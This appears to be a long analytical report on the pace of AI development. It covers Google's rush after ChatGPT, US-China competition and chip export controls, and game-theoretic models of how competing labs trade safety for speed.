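Google's response to ChatGPT is the best-documented case. Google had announced a conversational model, LaMDA, in 2021 but had not released it widely, partly because it feared that a chatbot's mistakes would damage the company's reputation. Within three weeks of ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022, Google's managers had declared a "code red" and moved teams to new AI products. The New York Times saw a company presentation in January 2023 that set out plans for more than 20 new products that year and described a faster route, called the "Green Lane", for reviewing whether AI products were fair and ethical. Google opened its chatbot, Bard, to the public on 21 March, 111 days after ChatGPT appeared.

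The evidence that ChatGPT made Google move faster is the reassigned staff, the internal plans, and the fact that Google already had the technology. The timing alone would prove little. After ChatGPT, Google became more willing to release the technology, and it saved time by shortening review and preparation. Nobody knows when it would have released LaMDA otherwise. Rushing also hurt Google in February, when a promotional answer from Bard contained a factual error and the market value of Google's parent company fell by about $100 billion in a day.

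The order of events in late 2025 was just as suggestive, but the evidence of cause was weaker. Zero Shot Press' *The November Revolution* describes how four labs released leading models within 24 days, beginning on 17 November. Training takes weeks or months, so no lab could have built its model in response to the first. At most, a lab could have moved up the release of a model that was nearly ready. After Gemini 3, OpenAI's Altman declared a "code red" of his own and put off work on advertising and other products to improve ChatGPT. But Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters that GPT-5.2 had been in development for many months and that the code red was not why it came out that week, though she had an obvious interest in denying that the company had rushed.

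Releases will also cluster by chance when labs release so often. Suppose OpenAI releases a model every 49 days and Anthropic, independently, releases one every 42. A Google launch on a random date would have about a 29 percent chance of falling within a week after one of those releases.

Google's change of schedule in 2026 falls between these two cases. By July, Google had fallen behind Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and it announced that it would move to monthly releases. Aragon Research's *Google Teases Gemini 4 after Record Q2* interprets this as an attempt to match competitors' speed. The gaps between Google's releases shrank soon afterwards, from 63 days to 23 and then 20, so the schedule did change. The motive is an analyst's inference, and no internal document like the 2023 presentation supports it. Google may also have released smaller updates more often because its larger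 model was late, although a delay matters much less to a company with no competitors ahead of it.

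## How the rivalry between the two countries bears on the pace

The American government could order every lab in the United States to slow down, but it has no such power over labs in China. Many officials and executives conclude from this that slowing down at all would be too risky for the United States.

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Altman and Musk publicly agreed. President Trump replied the next day that the United States was ahead of China and "frankly, I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" and suggested that winning would help with the risks. A day later he attacked what he called a conspiracy against AI (CNA, 2026, *Trump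 blasts 'sick conspiracy' against AI as warnings mount*). His allies dismissed the executives' concerns as overblown or self-serving (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*).

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the United States to compete fiercely to stay ahead. Later that year the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung collect these statements and reject the conclusion that the United States should race to stay ahead.

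The argument depends on four premises:

- China is trying to build the same thing, which is AGI or superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human).
- China is close enough to take the lead if the United States slows down.
- A Chinese success would be worse than the added risk of an accident from hurrying.
- The United States cannot spend part of its lead on safety.

### What China is trying to build

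China's published policy is mostly about spreading AI through the economy. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for more than 70 percent adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. It sets no target for building AGI. In September 2026 China was promoting cooperation and rejecting the description of AI governance as a contest, according to Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* (2026).

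Rendall and colleagues find that China does not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who considers the story of such a race "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They also see little of the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons. Chinese labs publish the weights of many of their best models, which a government would be unlikely to allow if it expected those models to decide a contest for world power.

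Several Chinese labs say they want to build AGI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, named it as his company's goal in 2024. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called it the company's primary objective in February 2025 and presented a plan for reaching superintelligence that September. China's Politburo also told officials in April 2023 to take the development of AGI seriously, although the Chinese phrase can mean "general-purpose AI" as well.

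Some Chinese companies are racing to build AGI, but nobody has shown that the Chinese state is. This affects the pace because a government that wanted AGI above all else could give one or two labs most of the country's chips. China has not visibly done this, but it could, and Rendall and colleagues warn that American talk of a race may persuade it to.

### How far behind the Chinese models are

The best-known estimate of the gap comes from Arena, a website where users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A rating system adapted from chess turns the votes into scores. Stanford HAI reports that in March 2026 the highest-rated American model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 1,503 and the highest-rated Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, scored 1,464. The American lead was 2.7 percent, and Stanford HAI concludes that the gap has "effectively closed".

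The percentage gap means very little, because the zero point of such ratings is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every score would cut the gap to 1.6 percent without making the models more alike. The 39-point gap is more informative when converted into votes. By the standard formula, users would prefer the American model in about 56 percent of comparisons. In February 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 was only five points behind, the figure was just under 51 percent. But users may not notice which model is better at hard problems, and labs can adapt their models to the site.

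The gap is wider on tests with harder tasks. CAISI (2026) gave DeepSeek V4 Pro nine tests in April and placed it about eight months behind the frontier, level with GPT-5. The tests DeepSeek chose put it about two months behind. CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, which makes bias less likely. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 led DeepSeek by 96 percent to 90 on a well-known public set of science questions, and by 78 percent to 44 on CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in another programming language. Over all the tests, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were more than ten times as high as DeepSeek's.

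Epoch AI found a similar lag on its general index of capabilities. Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. The best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, are about four months behind the leading models. But Epoch AI notes that the gap in scores is about as large as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. When the leaders improve faster, the lag in months can shrink while the difference in ability stays the same.

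Estimates of the gap from late 2026 disagree. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 3 percent in October, down from 9 percent in May and 15 percent earlier in the year, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). These figures evidently measure something different from Arena's scores. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University told the newspaper that the lag was two to three months. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world shortly after its July release, according to the Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). But Ahmed warned in November, in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026), that the gap could grow to nine months.

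Analysts disagree about the gap between Chinese and American models partly because they measure it differently. Labs release models only every few weeks or months, so an analyst can compare a Chinese model with the American model just above it, the one just below it, or a smooth line fitted through all of them. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers the fitted line because the other two methods overstate or understate the gap. All three methods leave out unreleased models.

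Most of the test results are consistent with Chinese labs being four to eight months behind American ones. With a gap of that size, China could take the lead if American labs stopped for a year, but probably not if they spent an extra month on testing.

### The difference in computing power

The gap in computing power is much wider than the gap in test scores. Chinese companies own only a small share of the world's AI chips, and Epoch AI's estimates for individual models from 2025 show a similar contrast:

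| Model | Developer | Training compute (operations) | Score on Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | xAI | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 |
| Qwen3-Max | Alibaba | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 145 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 145 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 139 |

Grok 4 used about 33 times as much training compute as Qwen3-Max but scored only two points higher, which is within the margin of error. Epoch AI calls the compute figures for the top three models speculative. Even so, GPT-5 beat Grok 4 with about an eighth of the compute, so Chinese labs are not the only ones that have used compute more efficiently.

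Chinese labs may also have saved compute through distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. American agencies have accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens*, reports that analysts do not think distillation is the only explanation.

Whether Chinese labs could take the lead depends partly on how much they rely on distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. A lab can catch up quickly this way, but it is hard to get ahead. If American labs slowed down, their models would improve more slowly, so the Chinese labs that learn from those models would slow down too, while labs that have found more efficient methods of their own would not.

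### DeepSeek and the debate in Washington

On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model whose performance was close to that of OpenAI's best reasoning model. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, recalls that hardly anyone had heard of the company before then. Within days, American technology shares had lost more than $1 trillion, though the fall was temporary. Trump called the release a "wake-up call" for American industry.

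The episode gave people who already wanted faster development a vivid example. In February Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". In March OpenAI cited DeepSeek when it asked the government to override state AI laws and to protect the use of copyrighted material for training. But DeepSeek does not explain the whole change in policy. Trump revoked his predecessor's main order on AI safety on the day R1 came out, a week before the market fell, and the commission had proposed its Manhattan Project two months earlier.

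Critics argued that export controls had failed, since DeepSeek had nearly matched the leading labs without their best chips. Amodei replied that costs had been falling at about this rate for years, and that a lab with efficient methods would be stronger if it could buy millions of chips. DeepSeek's founder had said that the chip restrictions were a bigger problem for him than money.

That autumn, after CAISI tested DeepSeek's models, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in a statement from NIST, CAISI's parent agency, that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind." The administration, which had treated a narrow gap as a reason to hurry, now treated a wide gap as proof that its policy was working. Kimi K3 reopened the debate in July 2026, when *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) described American AI policy as at a crossroads.

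### How export controls affect the pace

Export controls slow Chinese labs by limiting the number and quality of their chips. A lab with half as many chips must either spend about twice as long on the same training run or train a smaller model, and it can run fewer experiments beforehand. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and has tightened and loosened the rules several times since. Rendall and colleagues cite the decision to allow some sales of Nvidia's H200 chips as evidence that the US government has not always acted as if it were in a race.

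Chinese-made chips are not yet a full substitute for American ones. Yu Xiaohui, a former president of a Chinese government research academy, told China Daily that these chips often use different software systems, so developers spend extra time adapting their models. Many Chinese labs have therefore rented American chips in data centres abroad, which the rules on sales did not prevent. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to restrict this. It requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

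Moonshot trains its models mainly on computing power rented overseas. It usually releases a major model every six months and expects to need 12 months or more if it loses access to that computing power entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, but one source in Faisal's *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (2026) believes the US chip rule could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

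These are forecasts, and Moonshot's is for a complete loss of access, which a licensing rule may not cause. The rule was only a week old when the reports appeared, so it can hardly be the main reason GLM-5.5 was already late. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) also attributes the delays to new measures by OpenAI and Anthropic to stop distillation.

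If Moonshot's forecast is right, the effect would be large. If each new Kimi model is four months behind the frontier at release, and releases are six months apart, the lag grows to ten months before the next model arrives and averages seven. With 12 months between releases, it grows to 16 months and averages ten. The lag for China as a whole would grow less, because its many labs release models at different times.

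Slower Chinese releases do not necessarily slow American ones, because American labs compete mostly with one another. A larger lead over China does not ease that competition, though it does weaken the claim that China is about to overtake the United States. In the longer run, export controls on chips could speed up Chinese progress, since they give Chinese labs a reason to use chips more efficiently and Chinese chipmakers a reason to improve. The controls may also make it harder for the two governments to trust each other enough to agree on limits.

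### When racing pays

Whether a Chinese success would be worse than the added risk of an accident depends partly on a country's enmity towards its rival. Let a disaster be worth 0, a country's own safe success 1 and its rival's safe success 1 − e, where e is enmity. Suppose that if the United States yields, China wins, with a 10 percent risk of disaster. If both countries race, each has an even chance of winning, but the risk of disaster rises to 30 percent. The expected payoffs for the United States are:

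Yielding: 0.9 × (1 − e)

Racing: 0.7 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (1 − e)) = 0.7 × (1 − 0.5e)

Racing is the better choice for the United States only when enmity, e, exceeds about 0.36. At an enmity of 0.2, yielding is worth 0.72 and racing 0.63. At an enmity of 1, yielding is worth nothing, so the United States would race even if racing carried a 90 percent risk of disaster.

Some supporters of racing seem to have an enmity near 1, meaning they consider a rival's victory almost as bad as an AI disaster. Aschenbrenner feared that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent. Rendall and colleagues consider that fear reasonable but point out that an American monopoly could also help a dictator at home. They quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who recall the Cold War phrase "better dead than Red" and warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of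 AI rather than fall behind.

Racing could also lead to war. Rendall and colleagues think that a nuclear power might risk war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, and that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more dangerous. If the danger of war raised racing's total risk to 50 percent, racing would be worthwhile only above an enmity of about 0.62.

The payoffs so far do not show whether the rivalry is a prisoner's dilemma, because that also depends on what happens if China slows down. Suppose that a country that races alone wins, with a 10 percent risk of disaster. If both slow down, each has an even chance of winning and the risk is 2 percent. Each country's best choice then depends on its enmity:

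| Enmity | If the rival slows down | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.16 | Slow down | Slow down |
| 0.16 to 0.36 | Race | Slow down |
| Above 0.36 | Race | Race |

Only the bottom row is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country races regardless of what the other does. At an enmity of 0.5, each expects a payoff of 0.525 when both race, but would expect 0.735 if both slowed down. In the middle row, one country races and the other slows down. In the top row, neither has a reason to race.

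The dilemma can also disappear when enmity is high, if one country racing alone is dangerous enough. Suppose enmity is still 0.5, but the risk is 30 percent when one country races and 40 percent when both do. If the rival slows down, slowing down is now worth 0.735 and racing 0.70. If the rival races, racing is worth 0.45 and slowing down 0.35. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Each government would slow down if it were confident that the other was doing the same, so reliable inspections might be enough to sustain an agreement. In a prisoner's dilemma, inspections would have to come with penalties, because each side would still gain by cheating.

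Experts disagree about which game from game theory best describes the race. A 2025 RAND Corporation report on the race to AGI has the words "a prisoner's dilemma" in its title. Katja Grace, who runs large surveys of AI researchers, argued in *Time* in 2023 that AI is not an arms race. She compared it to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore, where one person's sprint could drown everyone. Which game fits depends largely on how likely a disaster is, and no test of today's models can settle that.

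### Whether a lead can pay for safety

The example also assumes that a country that slows down is certain to lose, but a country with a lead might slow down and still win. Aschenbrenner argued for racing partly so that the United States could build a healthy lead and later "cash in" part of it for extra safety work. If slowing down kept the risk at 10 percent and still left the United States an even chance of winning, it would be better than racing at every level of enmity. If slowing down cut the chance of winning to one in four, racing would be better above an enmity of about 0.62.

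The size of the American lead limits how long labs in the United States can spend on testing without falling behind China. With a seven-month lead, they could spend three months on testing and still be four months ahead, but with a two-month lead, the same delay would put China ahead.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States would use its lead this way. Aschenbrenner's plan assumes that China would not attack before the United States reached superintelligence and would accept American terms afterwards. It also assumes that the U.S. government cares about safety, but Rendall and colleagues find that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people intend. Trump's reply to Amodei supports their view, since he spoke of the lead only as something to keep.

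No single company can use the American lead over China to slow down, because the lead belongs to the industry as a whole. If Anthropic stopped for three months, it would probably fall behind OpenAI and Google well before DeepSeek caught up with it. The leading American labs would have to slow down together, by agreement or because the government required it.

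## A basic model of teams that trade safety for speed

Any agreement to slow down has to overcome each lab's own reasons to hurry. In the two-lab example, each lab had one rival and one choice, whether to test. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) allows for any number of rivals and any degree of care. Several later models of AI races build on this short report, written for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

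### The set-up

In the model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, which stands for its talent, money and other resources. The value of c is random, with every value from 0 to μ equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works safely.

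As in the two-country example, a team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if a rival succeeds. All teams have the same enmity, e.

The value of μ determines how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. Going from no precautions to complete safety always lowers a team's score by one point. If μ is 10, that point is a tenth of the range of capabilities, and a strong team can take full precautions and still win. If μ is 0.5, a team with no precautions beats a completely safe one however skilled the safe team is.

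### When no team knows any capability

Suppose that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build.

All teams are then in the same position and choose the same s, so each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, there are two effects:

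- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, the probability that its best rival was ahead by less than ε. Winning instead of letting that rival win is worth s − (1 − e)s, or es, so the team gains εes/μ.
- If it would have won anyway, which has probability 1/n, its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster. This costs the team ε/n.

In equilibrium the gain and the loss are equal, so es/μ = 1/n, which gives:

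s = μ/(en)

If μ is at least en, teams choose complete safety. Otherwise, the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en). With μ = 2 and e = 1, two teams choose complete safety and avoid disaster, while five teams choose a safety level of 0.4 and face a 60 percent probability of disaster.

The extra rivals make precautions less worthwhile, because a team with one chance in five of winning benefits from its own precautions only one time in five. They don't make cutting corners more effective, since it raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ for any number of teams.

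### When each team knows only its own capability

If each team knows its own capability, x, but not its rivals', its safety can depend on x. The strongest team still wins in equilibrium, so a team wins with probability (x/μ)^(n−1), the chance that all its rivals are weaker. Comparing the gain and loss from a small cut in safety, as before, gives the condition e(n − 1)s = x(1 − s′), where s′ is the rate at which safety rises with capability. The solution is a straight line:

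s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1

Weak teams take the most risk. They seldom win, so they seldom suffer from their own lack of care. Averaging over the possible winners gives the probability of disaster:

- 1 − nμ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) if μ is below en − e + 1
- (en − e + 1)^n/((n + 1)μ^n) if μ is larger

With μ = 2 and e = 1, the probability is 33 percent for two teams and 67 percent for five. When none of the five teams knew its capability, every team chose a safety level of 0.4. When each knows its own, only a team of the highest possible capability chooses 0.4, and all the others choose less. Learning its own capability therefore never makes a team more careful in this model, and it makes most teams less careful.

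### When every capability is public

If everyone knows everyone's capability, only the best two teams matter. The leader takes as much care as it can without giving the second team a reason to overtake it. If the leader is ahead by Δ, its safety level is:

s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1

Suppose enmity is 0.5 and the lead is 0.2. The leader then chooses a safety level of 0.4. To overtake it, the second team would have to choose a level just below 0.2, which would give it an expected payoff of just under 0.2. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so it has nothing to gain by overtaking.

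If μ is below the enmity e, the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)). If μ is larger than e, the probability is higher by (μ − e)^(n+1)/(e(n + 1)μ^n). The average gap between the best two teams shrinks as the number of teams grows. With μ = 2, it is 0.67 for two teams and 0.33 for five. At an enmity of 1, the probability of disaster rises from 42 percent with two teams to 67 percent with five.

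The table gives the probability of disaster for these cases and for some with lower enmity or a larger role for skill:

| μ | Enmity | Teams | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 4.7% | 12% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 4.0% | 27% |

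These percentages show which changes raise or lower the risk, but they don't estimate real risks, because nobody has measured μ or e for AI labs. In the model, lower enmity, a higher μ and ignorance among the teams never make the race more dangerous.

In this model, disaster can become more or less likely when teams know more about each other, although the paper's abstract says that this knowledge increases the danger. With two teams, μ = 0.2 and e = 0.2, the probability of disaster is 89 percent when information is private and 67 percent when it is public. Public information is worse when skill matters a lot, because the winner is dangerous if the top two teams are close in capability. When information is private, the winner is dangerous only if its own capability is low, which means that every team must be weak. Today's frontier labs are between the two cases, since they can test one another's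 released models but not the unreleased ones.

### A case where more teams are safer

The bottom two rows of the table are an exception. With private information, μ = 4 and e = 0.5, five teams are slightly safer than two. Armstrong and colleagues explain that only teams with low capability take risks, and that the best of many teams is unlikely to be one of them.

This is right, but adding teams also has an effect that lowers the risk. A team chooses complete safety if its capability is above 1.5 in a two-team race, or above 3 in a five-team race. The winner therefore takes some risk more often with five teams (24 percent of the time) than with two (14 percent). But when the winner of a five-team race falls below the threshold, it is usually only just below it, and its average probability of causing a disaster is one in six, compared with one in three in a two-team race. Multiplying the two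 figures gives an overall probability of disaster of 4.0 percent with five teams and 4.7 percent with two.

At the same values of μ and e, the exception holds only up to three or four teams, where the risk is lowest, at about 3 percent. The risk rises to 6 percent with six teams and 34 percent with ten. With no information or public information, adding teams never lowers the risk. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that encouraging teams to merge would usually help, although later models qualify their findings on both information and the number of teams.

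### Luck, the prize and later decisions

In the model, the team with the highest score always wins, so between two equal teams the smallest cut in safety decides the race. If capabilities are public and two teams are exactly equal, both take no precautions at all, even if their enmity is very low. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replace this rule with one in which a lead only improves the odds of winning, by an amount that depends on a number they call decisiveness, m. This makes teams more careful, because cutting safety no longer guarantees a win. In their version, two equal teams with an enmity of 1 choose a safety level of 2/m, which is 0.2 if m is 10 and 0.4 if m is 5. If m is 2 or less, they choose complete safety.

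The basic model also has only one prize, whereas real labs earn money from every AI model they release, and a lab in third place can still have a large business. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models a race of many rounds in which two teams share the income from each round in proportion to their speed and also compete for a final prize. This gives a team a reason to hurry even if it has no chance of finishing first, which a team in third place lacks in Armstrong and colleagues' model with public information.

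Sharing the final prize has the opposite effect. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* adds to the model a promise by every team to give part of its winnings to good causes. Suppose that teams promise half, and that they consider money given away to be 40 percent as bad as a disaster. An enmity of 1 then has the same effect as one of 0.625. With five teams, no information and μ = 2, the probability of disaster falls from 60 to 36 percent. The promise only works if teams trust the winner to keep it.

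Each team also chooses its safety level once, before the race is decided. A real lab can change its safety level when a model begins to look dangerous, as OpenAI did when it restricted Astra in August 2026. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms choose their speed continuously, and both may hold back if safety research advances quickly or the hazard is high. Armstrong and colleagues instead expect that in a race that takes time, each team will keep lowering its precautions a little in response to the others until they reach the equilibrium.

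Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, give two countries a choice between pausing completely and racing with a 15 percent risk of disaster. They also let a disaster do more harm than winning does good. They present this as a departure from the original model, but that model can already represent it as low enmity. If a country values its own success at 1, its rival's at 0 and a disaster at −C, its enmity is 1/(1 + C).

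The larger change is that a country can no longer speed up by taking a tiny extra risk. For two equal countries with little uncertainty about the technology, the paper's formulas imply that both pausing is an equilibrium once C exceeds about 1.6 (an enmity of 0.39). Both racing remains an equilibrium until C reaches about 8.9 (an enmity of 0.10). Between those values, the outcome depends on whether each country trusts the other to pause. The 15 percent is an assumption based on surveys of AI researchers, and a different figure would change both thresholds.

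### Unequal enmity and disasters caused by losers

Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity towards every other, but real rivals differ in how hostile they are. Musk's emails about DeepMind show much more hostility than OpenAI's later promise to help a careful competitor. If we apply the same reasoning to two teams with different enmities and public information, the leader's safety depends only on the follower's enmity. If the lead is 0.3 and the follower's enmity is 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 even if it has no enmity. If the follower's enmity were 0.5, the leader could choose 0.6. A lab that wants the leader to be careful can therefore help by being less hostile to the leader's success.

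Enmity also depends on how much a team would lose by coming second, not only on how much it dislikes its rivals. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that even bitter rivals would not take great risks to build a slightly better fighter jet first, because losing would do them little harm. A lab's enmity would therefore rise if it came to see second place as worth much less, even if its opinion of its competitors stayed the same.

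The model is too optimistic because it assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. A losing lab may already have run dangerous tests, and Roussel and colleagues note that it may keep developing its own AI after the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues let overall safety depend partly on the loser. With two teams, no information, μ = 2 and e = 1, the original model predicts complete safety. If the winner and loser contribute equally to overall safety and the higher score still always wins, their formula gives a safety level of 0.5, which raises the probability of disaster from zero to 50 percent. Each team now bears less of the consequence of its own choice, so it chooses a lower level of safety.

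### When safety work makes a product better

The model depends on safety lowering a team's score. One objection is that customers want products that work reliably, so some safety work should help a lab compete.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gives the example of travel agencies that answer customers with a chatbot. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. Each agency therefore gains by paying for safer behaviour, either by training the model itself or through the fee it pays the model's supplier. In Tsoy's analysis, competition generally makes the agencies invest more in safety than would maximise their joint profit, because fewer accidents lower an agency's costs and let it take customers from the others. If five agencies offer moderately similar services, and doubling safety training halves accidents,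 then by Tsoy's formulas they do about 50 percent more of that training than would maximise joint profit.

The model supplier has a weaker incentive and may invest too little, because it receives only part of the benefit through its fees. Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risks and considers only smaller errors that more training data can reduce. The result therefore supports the objection for faults that customers notice, but not for the risk of a disaster that affects everyone.

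Safety training can also make a model less useful, a loss that researchers call the safety tax or alignment tax. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which better safety went with larger losses in a reasoning model's general ability. Newer methods reduced this to a slight loss. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), another survey, concludes that such studies measure different things and don't justify assuming that a loss is unavoidable. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), researchers added synthetic examples to the data for a model's first stage of training, which improved its alignment with only a marginal effect on general abilities. The loss from safety training therefore seems small with good methods, but these studies measure only what a model can do, not the delay that testing causes.

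How much the objection changes the result depends on which safety work lowers a team's score only a little. Suppose that every step towards safety lowers the score by half as much as before. Five teams with no information, μ = 2 and e = 1 then double their safety level from 0.4 to 0.8, and the probability of disaster falls from 60 to 20 percent. If every step improved the product, all teams would choose complete safety and the race would do no harm.

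Now suppose instead that the first safety steps don't slow teams down, but the rest slow them as much as before. If teams can reach a safety level of 0.3 without losing speed, they still stop at 0.4, because the next step would reduce their chance of winning by the same amount as before. The probability of disaster stays at 60 percent. Safety work that doesn't slow teams down lowers this probability only when it takes them beyond the level they would have chosen anyway. If it takes them to 0.7, the probability falls to 30 percent.

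Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* describes a similar effect in a related model. When a breakthrough makes AI safer at any given level of performance, companies respond by taking more risk to outperform their rivals, which can cancel the whole safety benefit. This does not happen with a company that already performs as well as it practically can, because it cannot turn the extra safety into speed.

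Some safety steps, such as training a chatbot to give fewer wrong answers, probably don't set a team back in the race. Spending weeks testing whether a model would evade human control probably does, unless customers or governments insist on it.

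## What later models say about the number of labs, speed and shared risk

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, each team decides only how careful to be, and adding teams usually makes a disaster more likely. Real labs also decide how to divide their resources, how fast to move and when to release an AI system. Economists built several models of these decisions in 2025 and 2026, most of which treat disaster as a shared hazard. Their results differ on whether fewer labs would be safer and whether labs should know more about one another, mainly because the models hold different things fixed.

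### Splitting a fixed pool of resources

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of disaster but delays AGI. When more firms divide the same total resources, each puts a larger share of its own into speed. The industry then reaches AGI sooner and with a higher risk of disaster.

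A simplified version of such a race shows why. Suppose n equal firms split a fixed pool of resources, and each spends a fraction x of its part on speed. A firm's chance of winning is its share of all spending on speed, and the winner's AI causes a disaster with probability x. A safe win gives the winner a payoff of 1 and the others 0, while a disaster gives every firm −1.

If one firm raises x by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε(n − 1)/(n²x). Winning in place of a rival is worth 1 − x, because the risk of disaster is the same whoever wins. But the firm would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε. This costs it 2, the lost prize plus the harm. The gain and the loss are equal when:

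x = (n − 1)/(3n − 1)

With more firms, rivals hold more of the total chance of winning, so each firm has more to take from them by speeding up.

| Firms | Share spent on speed, and chance of disaster | Expected payoff of each firm | Payoff of a firm that quits alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| 3 | 25% | 0 | −0.25 |
| 5 | 29% | −0.14 | −0.29 |
| 10 | 31% | −0.24 | −0.31 |

With more than three firms, each would be better off if nobody built AGI. But a firm that quits alone is even worse off than if it stayed in, because it gives up its chance of the prize and is still exposed to the other firms' mistakes. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find a critical market size of this kind in their own model. Dziuda explains in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that such firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins." The figure of three comes from the simplified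 payoffs, and nobody has estimated the critical size for real labs.

This may explain why executives ask for regulation while their firms spend billions on the race. A rule that binds every firm could leave each of them better off, so their calls for one may be both sincere and self-interested.

Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that the effect on the risk of disaster reverses at the critical size. In a market with few firms, more resources can make AGI safer because firms spend part of them on safety, so a limit on chips could increase the risk. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

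### What a month of delay is worth

In Gan's model, each lab has its own computing power and chooses only how much of it to spend on capability research, while safety research stays at 5 percent. The model covers the period from the first AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to the first that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the labs slow down, safety knowledge has more time to build up before each new level of capability, which lowers the hazard, but the labs also spend longer at each level, which raises it. Gan defines the value of a month, V, as the net reduction in hazard from one more month of delay.

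Under a common rule, all N labs slow down together, so no lab's chance of winning the commercial prize changes. Each extra month of delay costs them r, the monthly discount rate, because their profits arrive a month later. Their joint profit is therefore highest where V = r.

A lab that decides for itself faces a different calculation:

1. Its own research causes only one Nth of the industry's hazard, so by waiting a month it removes V/N.
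2. It loses r, as under the common rule.
3. It also loses some of its chance of winning. In Gan's model, each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^κ, where κ measures how much the market rewards arriving early. Among equal labs, one month's delay lowers the probability of winning by about κ(N − 1)/N².
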